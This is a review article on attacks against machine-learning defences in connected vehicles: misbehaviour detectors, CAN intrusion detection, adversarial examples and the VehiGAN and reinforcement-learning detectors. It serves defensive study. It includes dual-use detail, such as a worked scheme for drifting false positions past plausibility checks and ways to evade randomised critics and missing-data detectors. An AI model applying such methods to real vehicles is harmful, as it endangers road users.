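# The arms race between attackers and machine-learning defences in connected and self-driving vehicles

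## Connected vehicles, learned detectors and how they are attacked

A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment and pedestrians' devices, which is known as vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. These radio links and the wired networks inside each vehicle make up the vehicular network. A self-driving vehicle steers and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a journey. Designers of both kinds of vehicle use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

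An attacker who finds where a learned model errs can exploit the error, for instance to get a false message past a detector or to make a camera misread a sign. Defenders then repair the model, and attackers study the repaired version. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies this contest. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems. It leaves the theft of passwords and signing keys to ordinary cybersecurity.

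### Where the learned models sit

Each connected vehicle broadcasts a short signed safety message several times a second, giving its position, speed and heading. The North American format is the Basic Safety Message (BSM), and the European format is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* (Boualouache and Engel) also describes a collective perception message, which vehicles use to share what their sensors have detected about pedestrians, obstacles and cars that have no radio.

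Standards bodies have designed a public key infrastructure to protect this traffic. An authority issues certificates to each vehicle, the vehicle signs every message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature against the certificate. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of a valid certificate and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its content is true. If an owner tampers with a car's software so that it reports a position forty metres ahead of the real one, the car still signs the message and the signature passes every check. Talpur and Gurusamy (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks*, say that authentication methods in general cannot establish whether a transmitted value is spoofed or real. Boualouache and Engel write that cryptography keeps outsiders off the network, but that an insider with valid credentials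 can still falsify positions or drop messages.

Misbehaviour detectors address this gap. These programs judge whether the content of a correctly signed message is true, for example by comparing it with the sender's earlier messages or with data from the receiver's sensors. A vehicle can report its suspicions to a misbehaviour authority, a central body that can order a sender's certificates to be revoked. Boualouache and Engel found 92 papers on misbehaviour detectors that use machine learning.

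Small computers called electronic control units run a vehicle's engine, brakes and steering. They exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. In the classic CAN standard, these messages carry no sender authentication, so a control unit acts on any well-formed message it receives, whichever device sent it. Qayyum, Usama and colleagues (2019), in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a self-driving vehicle's sensors send critical readings to onboard devices over the same bus. An intrusion detection system monitors this traffic and flags suspected attacks. One based on machine learning typically learns what normal traffic looks like from recordings.

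Self-driving vehicles also use learned models to drive. Neural networks, which are layered functions with many adjustable numbers, find other road users in camera images, read road signs, and detect obstacles in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Some networks compute a steering angle directly from a camera image.

The consequences of an error depend on where the model is used. Misbehaviour detectors and intrusion detection systems are defences, so an attacker who evades one leaves the vehicle as exposed as it was before the detector was installed, unless the vehicle has come to depend on the detector's output. A perception network has no such fallback, because it performs the driving task and any defence has to be added around it.

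### Evasion and poisoning

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until they fit a set of examples. After deployment, the trained model processes new inputs. A poisoning attack corrupts the data or updates used to train the model. An evasion attack changes the deployed model's input but not the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example, which Vassilev and colleagues define as a modified sample that induces a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave.

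Poisoning requires access to the training process, and a vehicle maker that retrains on data from the road gives attackers some access. The risk is greater in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server, because any participant can send a malicious update. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a chosen pattern appears in the input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reproduces an example in which a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carries the pattern.

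Evasion lends itself to exact description. Write f for the model, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The attacker solves:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ Φ(x)

Here d measures the size of the change, the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) requires the output to change, and Φ(x) is the set of changes the attacker can make. For a misbehaviour detector, x could be a false safety message the detector flags, and x′ the nearest feasible message it accepts. For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel, which spreads a faint disturbance over the whole picture. Other measures lead to large changes in a few pixels.

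Biggio and Roli regard the search for the smallest change as the wrong test of security. It suits a researcher who wants to know how sensitive a model is. A real attacker with a given budget would rather spend all of it and make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Their version therefore fixes the budget d_max and maximises the error:

maximise [highest score of any wrong class at x′] − [score of the true class at x′], subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

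Repeating this with increasing budgets gives a curve of accuracy against attack strength. Researchers drew such curves for the vision system of a humanoid robot that distinguishes 28 household objects. A defence that rejected inputs unlike the training data worked only against small changes. With larger changes, the robot's network computed nearly the same internal features for an altered image of a detergent bottle as for an image of a cup, though a person would still see detergent. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, therefore means little unless the budget is also given.

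For large networks no formula gives the exact solution, and attackers approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to do so in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. It depends on the model's parameters, the input x and the correct label. The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to x, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each element of the input, such as a pixel, increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the step size, so no pixel changes by more than ε. Training also uses a gradient of the loss, but it changes the parameters to lower the loss, while the attack leaves the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. To obtain a particular wrong answer, the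 attacker computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a change too faint to see can alter a model's answer. A linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε·m·n. For a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels, with an average weight size of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, each pixel contributes 0.00007. Together, the 40,000 pixels shift the total by 2.8, which can easily be enough to change the answer. The researchers argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur in them.

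Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel out. In their experiments on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. Training a network of this kind on images with random noise left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Training it on adversarial examples, a defence now known as adversarial training, reduced the rate to 17.9%. A camera system's good performance in rain or on grainy images is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker.

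### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Vassilev and colleagues also include adaptive attacks in this category, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence they must beat. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its trained parameters. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. For example, anyone attacking a sign reader knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of signs.

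Hiding a model's internals is a weak protection. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models that they could only query. They used the target to label a small set of inputs and trained a surrogate model on the results. They then used the surrogate to find where the target's answers were likely to change, queried new points there, and retrained the surrogate. Once it resembled the target, they computed adversarial examples on it with ordinary white-box methods and submitted these to the target. Three commercial hosting services had trained the target models for the team's own accounts, and those models misclassified 84.24%, 88.94% and 96.19% of the examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reported the two higher rates with only 800 queries.

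The examples carried over because two models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers call this transfer, and it works between quite different kinds of model, including decision trees, which have no gradient. It also undermines defences that only hide the model's gradient, since the attacker can use the surrogate's instead.

Carmakers usually install the same trained model in a whole series of vehicles, which helps a black-box attacker. Someone who buys one car, or one control unit from a scrapyard, may have a copy of the model to query for as long as they need. Extracting the parameters from that copy would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one.

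### Limits from physics and message formats

An attacker in a laboratory can often set every pixel freely, but the feasible set Φ(x) is much smaller on the road. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous these attacks are is about how large that set is.

The fields of a false safety message must follow fixed formats and ranges and agree with one another. For example, a car that claims to travel at 20 metres per second and sends ten messages a second must advance about two metres between messages, roughly along its stated heading. An attacker who changes each number separately, as the gradient sign formula would, soon produces a message that fails even simple plausibility checks. The altered message must also still deceive its receivers as the attacker intended, so moving a phantom car off the road into a field to evade the detector would defeat the purpose. CAN messages are even more constrained,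 because changing a byte may produce a different command or no command at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network traffic and phishing data in which methods developed for images, applied unchanged, produced infeasible examples. Attackers in such domains have to build the constraints into their search for adversarial examples.

Attacks on cameras and LiDAR face different limits. The attacker alters a physical object, which the sensor sees from varying distances and angles and in varying light. The attacker cannot change the background, so the search for a perturbation is limited to the surface of the object, such as a road sign. The standard way to handle varying views is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker raises the average loss over many simulated views of the altered object instead of the loss on one image. The resulting alteration is usually larger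 and easier to see than a digital perturbation, though passers-by may mistake it for graffiti or wear.

### Fixed models on a changing road

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Ordinary neural networks are deterministic once in service, since their parameters no longer change and the rest is arithmetic. A detector with a memory can also be deterministic, even if it treats identical messages differently. For example, a detector that keeps a sender's last ten messages may accept a message and reject an identical one a minute later, because the messages stored in its internal state have changed.

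A fixed model f can still give unpredictable results on the road because its input varies. The input is x = g(s, n), where s is the scene and n is whatever differs between two looks at it, such as sensor noise, vibration, sunlight and the car's own motion. Two passes by the same sign therefore produce different images, and a network may read the sign correctly in one frame and wrongly in the next, although it would repeat either answer if an engineer replayed that frame.

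A fixed model lets an attacker with a copy test thousands of inputs offline and use only one that works against the real system, so the failures raise no alarms on the road. How well the offline results carry over depends on how much of the input the attacker controls. Someone who sends radio or CAN messages chooses the bits, and if they also know the detector's state, a message that passes offline will also pass on the road. Someone who alters a sign controls s but not n, so they have to test over many values of n and can establish only a probability of success. An attacker who has only a surrogate model also risks the example not transferring to the real one. A randomised defence restores some uncertainty, even for digital inputs, by basing part of its decision on a draw that the attacker cannot predict. For example, the misbehaviour detector VehiGAN randomly picks which of its models to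 apply to a message.

### The arms race from spam to vehicles

Spam filters were the first learned models to face opponents who rewrote their inputs every day. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that nearly all data-mining methods assumed data that did not react to the miner. A filter's performance could therefore collapse soon after release, and the only remedy was to rebuild it by hand repeatedly. They treated the problem as a game and computed the filter that does best against the spammer's best reply. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of an all-knowing spammer and asked how someone could learn enough about a filter to beat it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues extended the question to machine learning as a whole and divided attacks into those on training and those on the finished model.

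Biggio and Roli use spam to illustrate the "reactive arms race", in which an attacker analyses and breaks the existing defence, then the designer analyses the attack and patches the defence. Filters analysed text, so from 2005 spammers put their text into images. Defenders collected signatures of known spam images and ran text recognition on suspect ones. Spammers then covered the images with random patterns. Defenders trained new classifiers on the visual features of these images, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

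*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) argues that patching a system after each attack leaves it open to the next one. The proactive alternative is for the defender to model the likely attacker before release, simulate attacks, add countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeat the process. According to *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), this approach slows the arms race by making each attack require more time, skill and money, but does not end it. The 2014 work also acknowledges that in certain abstract models, a defender who keeps learning from attacks can do about as well as one who plans ahead. Waiting to learn from attacks is riskier for a carmaker than for the operator of a spam filter, because the first attack on a car may cause a collision, while letting a bad message through does little harm.

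A detector that withstands one simulated attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion they could devise. The evasion succeeded for 0.025% of the files, and they attributed the detector's robustness to its nonlinear design. But their attack was suited to linear models. Biggio and colleagues evaded nonlinear detectors by following the gradient of the detector's function, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this method to show that PDF detectors were vulnerable.

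Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks at about that time, and a much larger group of researchers then repeated the cycle. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another used adaptive attacks to bypass thirteen published defences. They consider three kinds of defence to have held up: adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input; and formal verification, which proves properties of the model's output. The first two reduce accuracy, and the third requires a great deal of computation.

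Attackers outside the laboratory have so far often used simpler methods than gradient attacks. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. Gradient attacks show how badly a model can fail, but they are not a forecast of what criminals will try.

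Qayyum and colleagues treated learned models in vehicles as a weak point, and reviewed attacks and defences from sensing to control. Talpur and Gurusamy surveyed machine learning mainly as a way to catch attacks that authentication misses. A misbehaviour detector belongs in both surveys because it is both a defence and a target. Designers add it because signatures cannot reveal that an insider is sending false messages. That insider holds valid certificates and perhaps a copy of the detector, and so is well placed to learn which false messages it accepts.

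## False messages between vehicles and the detectors that check them

The simplest misbehaviour detectors apply fixed plausibility rules to incoming safety messages. A receiver can discard a message that gives a speed no car reaches, or one that places the sender a hundred metres from where it was a tenth of a second earlier. These rules need no training data and little computation, but an insider who knows them can design false messages to pass them.

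### A lie that satisfies the rules

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) specification *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) sorts possible checks into five classes. Class 1 checks look for implausible values within a single message. Class 2 checks look for contradictions with earlier messages of the same type from the same sender. Class 3 checks compare the message with information the receiver has about its surroundings, for instance from a map, and Class 4 checks compare it with the receiver's own sensor readings. Class 5 checks compare it with the sender's messages of other types and with messages from other senders.

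If a car drives at 20 m/s and sends ten messages a second, it moves 2 m between messages. Its owner could alter the software to report a speed of 22 m/s and add 0.2 m to each step in its reported position. Each reported step would then be 2.2 m, which matches the reported speed, but after 5 seconds and 50 messages the reported position would be 10 m ahead of the real car.

A rule could still catch the switch from 20 to 22 m/s, because making it within one message interval implies an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road. A careful attacker can avoid this by raising the claimed speed at 1 m/s² for two seconds and reporting that acceleration as well. The false position is then 2 m ahead when the claimed speed reaches 22 m/s, and 10 m ahead 6 seconds after the increase began. A receiver that comes into radio range later never gets the messages sent during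 the increase.

If a following car uses only these messages to set its following distance, its real gap is 10 m shorter than the one it computes, which is half a second of travel at 20 m/s. Checks in Classes 1 and 2 cannot detect the lie, however well tuned, because the messages describe a journey that a car could have made, so a detector needs evidence that the attacker does not control.

Radar on the following car is the most direct check on the messages, because it measures the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap changes. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the radar shows a constant gap while the messages imply one that grows by 2 m every second. This mismatch in speed appears well before the position error exceeds the few metres common in satellite positioning. But radar cannot check messages from vehicles outside its line of sight, which is where V2X messages are most useful.

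A receiver can sometimes detect a false position from the direction of the radio signal. On a straight road, the true and false positions of a car ahead lie on the same bearing, so direction can't be used to tell them apart. At a crossroads, if a car 50 m away shifts its claimed position 10 m across the receiver's line of sight, that position is about 11 degrees off the direction of the signal. Signal strength is less useful, because in free space a move from 50 m to 60 m lowers the received power by only 1.6 decibels, and reflections from buildings and other vehicles can easily cause a larger change.

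Messages from other vehicles can help expose a car that reports a false position. A third car that can see it may report its true position in a collective perception message, though a malicious vehicle can invent objects in those messages too. The false position may also overlap with that of an honest car. If the false position moves ahead of the true one by 2 m every second, it reaches an honest car driving 30 m ahead at the same speed after 15 seconds, and both cars then report the same position.

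### VeReMi and the detectors trained on it

Researchers long had no common data for comparing detectors. In *VeReMi*, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) released message logs from simulated traffic and a record of what each vehicle was really doing. It was the first public dataset of its kind that others could reproduce and extend with new attacks. The paper's comparison of detectors suggested that combining several works better than using one.

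*Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) lists the five attacks in the original VeReMi, all of which falsify position. In the constant attack, a moving car keeps sending the same coordinates. The constant offset attack shifts the true position by a fixed amount. A third attack sends random coordinates, and a fourth adds a random offset to the true position. In the eventual stop attack, a car starts reporting that it has stopped. A later extension raised the number of attack types to 19. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), 30% of the vehicles in each of its simulations misbehave, and users create the labels themselves by comparing each transmitted value with the true one.

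Once labelled data was available, researchers trained models in place of hand-written rules. *AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these detectors. One uses an LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, and raises fewer false alarms on VeReMi than conventional detectors do. Another combines three kinds of classifier and reached an accuracy of 99.99%.

When the training and test messages come from the same attack generator, scores like that only show how well a model recognises the kinds of false message it was trained on. Some of these are crude, such as a car reporting a speed of 20 m/s while its coordinates never change, which a Class 2 rule would catch. A fixed dataset also doesn't include an attacker who studies the detector and chooses the next false message accordingly.

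Li and colleagues tested false messages that were more like the drifting position. They simulated platoons, in which vehicles drive close together and coordinate their speed by radio. The attacker added a constant or gradually growing offset to position, speed or acceleration, or changed these values together in a physically consistent way. The detector's input includes distance and relative speed as well as reported position, so it contains some of the evidence that an attacker cannot alter, even by keeping the false values consistent.

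The best result for a single vehicle was an F1 score of 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks caught. Based on its error counts, the model for whole platoons caught about 93% of attacked time steps but also flagged about 13% of undisturbed ones. The team labelled a time step as an attack only when a vehicle's motion differed from its motion in the same simulation without the attack. A detector trained on such labels detects a disturbance already under way but does not identify the sender responsible.

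### VehiGAN and the random choice of critics

A model trained on labelled lies may miss one that resembles none of them. Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues, in *VEHIGAN*, published in 2024, therefore trained their detector on honest traffic alone. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into imitation traffic, and the critic D assigns a score to each sample. In the Wasserstein variant that the team chose, training solves:

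min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

Here x is honest traffic and E stands for an average. Training adjusts the critic to score honest traffic high and imitations low, and adjusts the generator to raise the score of its imitations. As the imitations improve, the critic has to pick up finer differences. Only the critic goes into service, with its sign reversed to give an anomaly score:

s(x) = −D(x)

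The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold. In the tests against attackers, the team set this threshold at the 99th percentile of honest scores, so about 1% of honest traffic exceeds it. That rate is high for V2X, because the detector scores a sender's ten latest messages each time a new one arrives. A car with 50 honest neighbours, each sending ten messages a second, would compute 500 scores a second and raise about five false alarms. At the 99.99th percentile, the strictest setting the team mentions, it would still raise one every 20 seconds on average. Each set of ten messages shares nine with the one before, so the false alarms would come in clusters.

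The critics do not work on raw messages. A reported speed is a single number, and it does not match the change in x and y coordinates until someone brings in the heading θ. The team therefore splits each quantity into components:

v_x = v · cos θ, v_y = v · sin θ

In honest traffic, the change in position along one axis is close to v_x · Δt, and the change in speed is close to a_x · Δt, where a_x is the reported acceleration along that axis. Heading and turn rate have a similar relation. Twelve such features over ten messages form a small table, in which a false value in one field disrupts its relation to the others.

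Much of VehiGAN's performance comes from its features. Shahriar and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal input and flags whatever it reproduces badly, averaged 0.66 on the raw data. The same type of network averaged 0.93 on VehiGAN's features, compared with 0.89 for VehiGAN itself.

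These averages cover 35 misbehaviours that the team simulated in Boston traffic with VASP, a tool for generating false V2X messages. VehiGAN had the best or joint-best score on 20 of them, but to the two decimals published, it beat every rival method outright on only seven, mostly those involving false headings. When a car falsely reported a perpendicular heading, VehiGAN scored 0.90 and the autoencoder 0.81. On constant false acceleration, VehiGAN scored only 0.41, while the autoencoder scored 1.00. The team suspects that noisy acceleration values in the simulator disturbed the training of VehiGAN's critics.

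Every method failed to detect the constant position offset, with scores between 0.48 and 0.53. The features contain only changes in position, which a fixed shift does not alter. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that a detector needs the raw positions or a map to detect this offset. The drifting car from the worked example should be just as hard to detect, since it also preserves all the relations between the features.

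### Attacks on the critics

The team attacked a critic with the fast gradient sign method, using the anomaly score s in place of the loss. One attack adds the step to honest traffic to cause a false alarm. The other subtracts the step from a false message so that it might pass as honest.

The false-alarm attack worked well when the attacker had full knowledge of a single critic. Changing the sensor values by 1% (ε = 0.01) raised the false positive rate to about 50% on average over the ten best critics, and a 2% change raised it to close to 100%. Random noise of 1% had no effect. Most of the attack's effect disappeared when the attacker computed the changes on one critic and applied them to the other nine, although such transfer between models is useful to attackers elsewhere. At ε = 0.02, the transferred attacks caused false alarms in 25–70% of cases, compared with 20–60% for random noise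 of the same size. The team hypothesises that transfer was poor because GAN training gives each critic a differently shaped loss function.

It is less clear who could carry out the false-alarm attack, because altering another car's signed message invalidates the signature. To get an honest car flagged, an attacker would have to disturb that car's own sensors, for example by feeding it false satellite signals. The motive would be to get the car's certificates revoked, which reports based on such alarms could lead to.

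The attack meant to make false messages look honest failed against every critic. Shahriar and colleagues explain that the altered samples still fell outside the range of honest traffic, and they describe the critics as inherently robust. The evidence for that is thin, because the attack takes one step of fixed size and shifts every feature by the same amount, which can itself break the physical relations that the critic checks. An attacker could take many small steps and keep those relations intact. Detectors of malicious PDF files also looked robust until someone tried an attack suited to them. An attacker who uses the constant position offset doesn't need a gradient to hide the false messages.

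In *VehiGAN*, the journal version, Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues (2025) centre their threat model on an attacker who sends false data and masks them with adversarial changes. They repeat the claim that the detector is intrinsically robust to such attacks.

### What the random draw contributes

The VehiGAN team trained 60 critics and kept the m best, with m at most ten in the tests. Choosing the best required a set of known attacks, so the method still needs some labelled examples. For each decision, the detector picks k of the m critics at random and averages their scores. The reported improvement of about 92% in the false positive rate under a powerful adaptive attack is easy to attribute to this random selection.

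Shahriar and colleagues do not say which two rates they compared to get the 92% reduction. It could be a fall from 50%, the average for a single critic, to 4%, or from 80% to 6.4%. They report that the attack on the best single critic succeeded more than 80% of the time at ε = 0.01. The same altered inputs mostly caused under 5% false alarms in ensembles with at least five candidates and at least two of them deployed, even though the ensembles contained the attacked critic. When a stronger attacker used the gradients of all the critics together, the rate still fell below 5% for most ensembles with more than five candidates and at least five deployed.

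For a given number of candidates, false alarms under the attack on one critic fell as the detector deployed more of them. Deploying more critics also makes the selection less random, and at k = m every critic takes part in every decision, so no randomness remains. Detection without an attacker also improved with more critics. With ten candidates, average AUROC was 0.83 when the detector drew one critic at a time and 0.89 when it used all ten. The ensemble that came first on 20 of 35 misbehaviours also used all ten candidates, which made it deterministic. Averaging over different critics explains these results better than random selection does.

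There is a mathematical reason why the draw offers little against a well-informed attacker. Over all possible draws, the average of the k scores equals the average over all m critics:

mean over draws of (1/k) · Σ D_i(x) = (1/m) · Σ D_i(x)

The left-hand sum runs over the critics in the draw, and the right-hand sum runs over all m critics. An attacker who has copies of all the critics can follow the gradient of the right-hand side to change the expected score, whichever critics the vehicle picks. The attack again uses expectation over transformation, averaging over draws of critics where an attack on a road sign would average over viewing angles.

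The draw makes borderline cases unpredictable, which could help catch an attacker who keeps sending false messages. Suppose a false sequence passes each draw with a probability of 0.9. Over 50 messages with independent draws, it passes every time with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, an honest driver whose slightly unusual habits produce equally borderline messages is just as likely to trigger an alarm eventually. The published tests measure rates per decision, so they don't show how often either driver would be flagged over many messages.

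Computing time is a more practical reason to deploy only some of the critics. A compact critic took less than 0.4 milliseconds per decision on a desktop processor. At 0.4 milliseconds per decision, running ten critics one after another for 50 neighbours would take 2 seconds of computation for each second of traffic. Drawing two critics would cut this to 0.4 seconds.

### Lies hidden in missing data

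VehiGAN's tests assume that every message arrives complete. On the road, data goes missing when packets collide, buildings block signals or sensors fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) examines how these gaps affect detectors and whether an attacker can use them.

The researchers compared two deterministic detectors on VeReMi data. One is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. At each step, an LSTM takes in a window of messages and the policy's own earlier verdicts, then estimates the long-term reward of the verdicts "genuine" and "misbehaving". The policy picks the verdict with the higher estimate. Training penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm. The other detector is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and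 can handle missing values. It receives the same window of messages as one long row of numbers and has no memory beyond that window. The researchers set its threshold to favour catching attacks over avoiding false alarms.

With complete data, the policy was ahead on all five misbehaviours tested. Its F1 score for the constant position offset was 0.98, against 0.72 for XGBoost. VehiGAN and its rivals could not distinguish this offset from honest traffic. The difference may come from the input, because an earlier study by the same group, *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, fed its detector raw positions from the dataset. A model given raw positions can learn where the roads of one simulated city run and detect cars whose reported positions are beside them. How well this works in a city outside the training data is an open question.

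Sedar and Kalalas then removed between 1% and 20% of the values. In one pattern the gaps were purely random, and in two others the chance of a gap depended either on other, visible fields or on the missing value itself. The policy mostly kept its lead. But when 20% of values were missing at random, its F1 score for detecting a car that repeats a constant position dropped from 0.98 to 0.58, just below XGBoost's 0.59. (The paper's text gives 0.88, but the results table and the stated drop of 41% both point to 0.58.) XGBoost was also better at detecting random speeds once data were missing.

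#### Filling the natural gaps

The first attack exploits entries already missing from the data. The attacker knows the mean and standard deviation of each feature in honest traffic, but not the model. The attacker fills the missing entries with the mean and, for some of the features that vary most, shifts the value away from the mean by a multiple of the standard deviation. The large natural variation in these features makes the shift hard to notice. Sedar and Kalalas tested this attack on cars that report random speeds, a case in which the two detectors had performed about equally well.

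| Cause of the gaps | Share missing | Attack success against the policy | Attack success against XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | 1% | 71.57% | 4.78% |
| Purely random | 20% | 58.48% | 34.59% |
| Depends on the missing value | 1% | 73.25% | 4.14% |
| Depends on the missing value | 20% | 67.33% | 8.03% |
| Depends on other fields | 1% | 73.63% | 0.27% |
| Depends on other fields | 20% | 77.73% | 0.38% |

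The policy's accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 throughout, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Sedar and Kalalas do not formally define the attack's success rate, but it must refer to a smaller group of cases than all false messages, perhaps only the altered ones. If the attack had hidden 70% of all false messages, recall would be 0.3, and F1 could not exceed 0.46 even with no false alarms. The lowest F1 score under this attack was 0.78, which requires a recall of at least 0.64.

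With 20% of values missing, the policy oddly scored higher on random speeds under attack (an F1 of 0.88) than when the gaps were random and there was no attacker (0.77). Filling the gaps with typical values seems to have helped the policy overall while hiding particular false messages. An attack success rate without a matching figure for natural gaps therefore exaggerates what the attacker achieved.

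Sedar and Kalalas attribute the policy's weakness to its dependence on sequence. The filled-in values look like the incomplete but genuine data that the policy learned to tolerate, and each wrong verdict becomes part of the input to the next decision. XGBoost evaluates each window separately, and a few altered entries affect only some of its trees. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. XGBoost's threshold, set to catch more attacks, may also have made evasion harder. Both detectors are deterministic, so determinism alone cannot explain the difference.

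#### Removing good data

In the second attack, feature suppression, the data start out complete, and the attacker replaces some values with numbers 1.8 to 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, plus a little noise. The policy held up better this time. Its F1 score declined gradually from 0.98 at the weakest attack setting to 0.93 at the strongest. XGBoost was unaffected at the weakest setting, but its score fell to 0.83 at the next and stayed there.

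The plateau fits the way decision trees work. A tree compares a value with a cut-off, so once a suppressed value has dropped below every relevant cut-off, lowering it further doesn't change the result. The policy instead draws on evidence from a sequence of messages and loses that evidence gradually.

The two detectors also failed in different ways. The policy missed more attacks as suppression increased, while XGBoost began to flag legitimate cars as malicious. XGBoost's errors greatly help an attacker who wants to flood an operator with false alarms, but do little for one who wants to hide a false message. Sedar and Kalalas prefer the policy's gradual decline for critical uses because it is more predictable, though which error is worse depends on what happens after an alarm.

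Both attacks require considerable access, because the attacker has to write chosen values into the data stream that the detector processes on a computer at the edge of the network. An attacker who can only send messages from their own car can mark some fields as unavailable, but cannot choose the values used in their place.

### Misbehaviour reports in 2026

An alarm in one car protects at most that car. To get the sender of false messages removed from the network, the car has to convince a misbehaviour authority. ETSI published its current specification for reports to this authority in January 2026. A report contains the suspicious messages with the sender's certificate, the checks they failed and any further evidence those checks require, such as a reference to sensor readings. The reporting station signs and encrypts the report, and the authority can then verify the observation independently.

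To protect privacy, the design must prevent the authority from linking a car's short-term pseudonyms to its long-term identity. The specification's definition of misbehaviour also covers honest cars with faulty sensors, so a justified report does not prove an attack.

The North American counterpart is SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024), which sets out a general report format and the contents of reports for specific cases. Europe also has test specifications from ETSI. *ITS Misbehaviour Reporting; Interoperability tests specification* (2023) is for testing whether different implementations work together, and *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) is for testing whether they follow the standard.

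These documents specify the report in much more detail than the detector. ETSI leaves the question of when a suspicion justifies a report up to each implementation, and does not cover how the car itself reacts to a suspicious message. A manufacturer can therefore comply using fixed rules, VehiGAN or another method.

Deployment lags behind the standards. The June 2018 European certificate policy that ETSI cites postpones the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release, so manufacturers have a format for reports but no duty yet under that policy to send them. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the scarcity of real attack data to a lack of deployment, and all the detection rates above come from simulations. Tests and formats are ready in 2026, but it is much harder to find evidence of learned detectors reporting misbehaviour from cars in regular service.

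Reporting is also slow by design. A car may upload its reports over a mobile network, at a charging station or through the diagnostic port in a garage, and it does not wait for the authority's answer. Revocation can stop an attacker from deceiving other cars later, but the receiver has only its own checks in the seconds after a false message arrives.

### What a false message does to traffic

Recorded datasets such as VeReMi cannot show what happens in those seconds. A successor, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks, several driver profiles and fixed splits for training and testing, but its makers insert the attacks into messages after the simulation ends, so no car reacts to them. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) built a closed-loop test in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*. Received messages feed driving applications, the applications change a simulated car's speed, and the car's next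 message includes its new motion.

The team wrote 76 attack profiles for European message formats and sorted them into nine groups, including false speeds, replayed messages and invented vehicles. Each run simulated an hour with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers, and no active misbehaviour detector. Another 150 vehicles ran applications that adjusted their speed in response to messages. These applications covered following the car ahead, emergency braking and collision risk at intersections.

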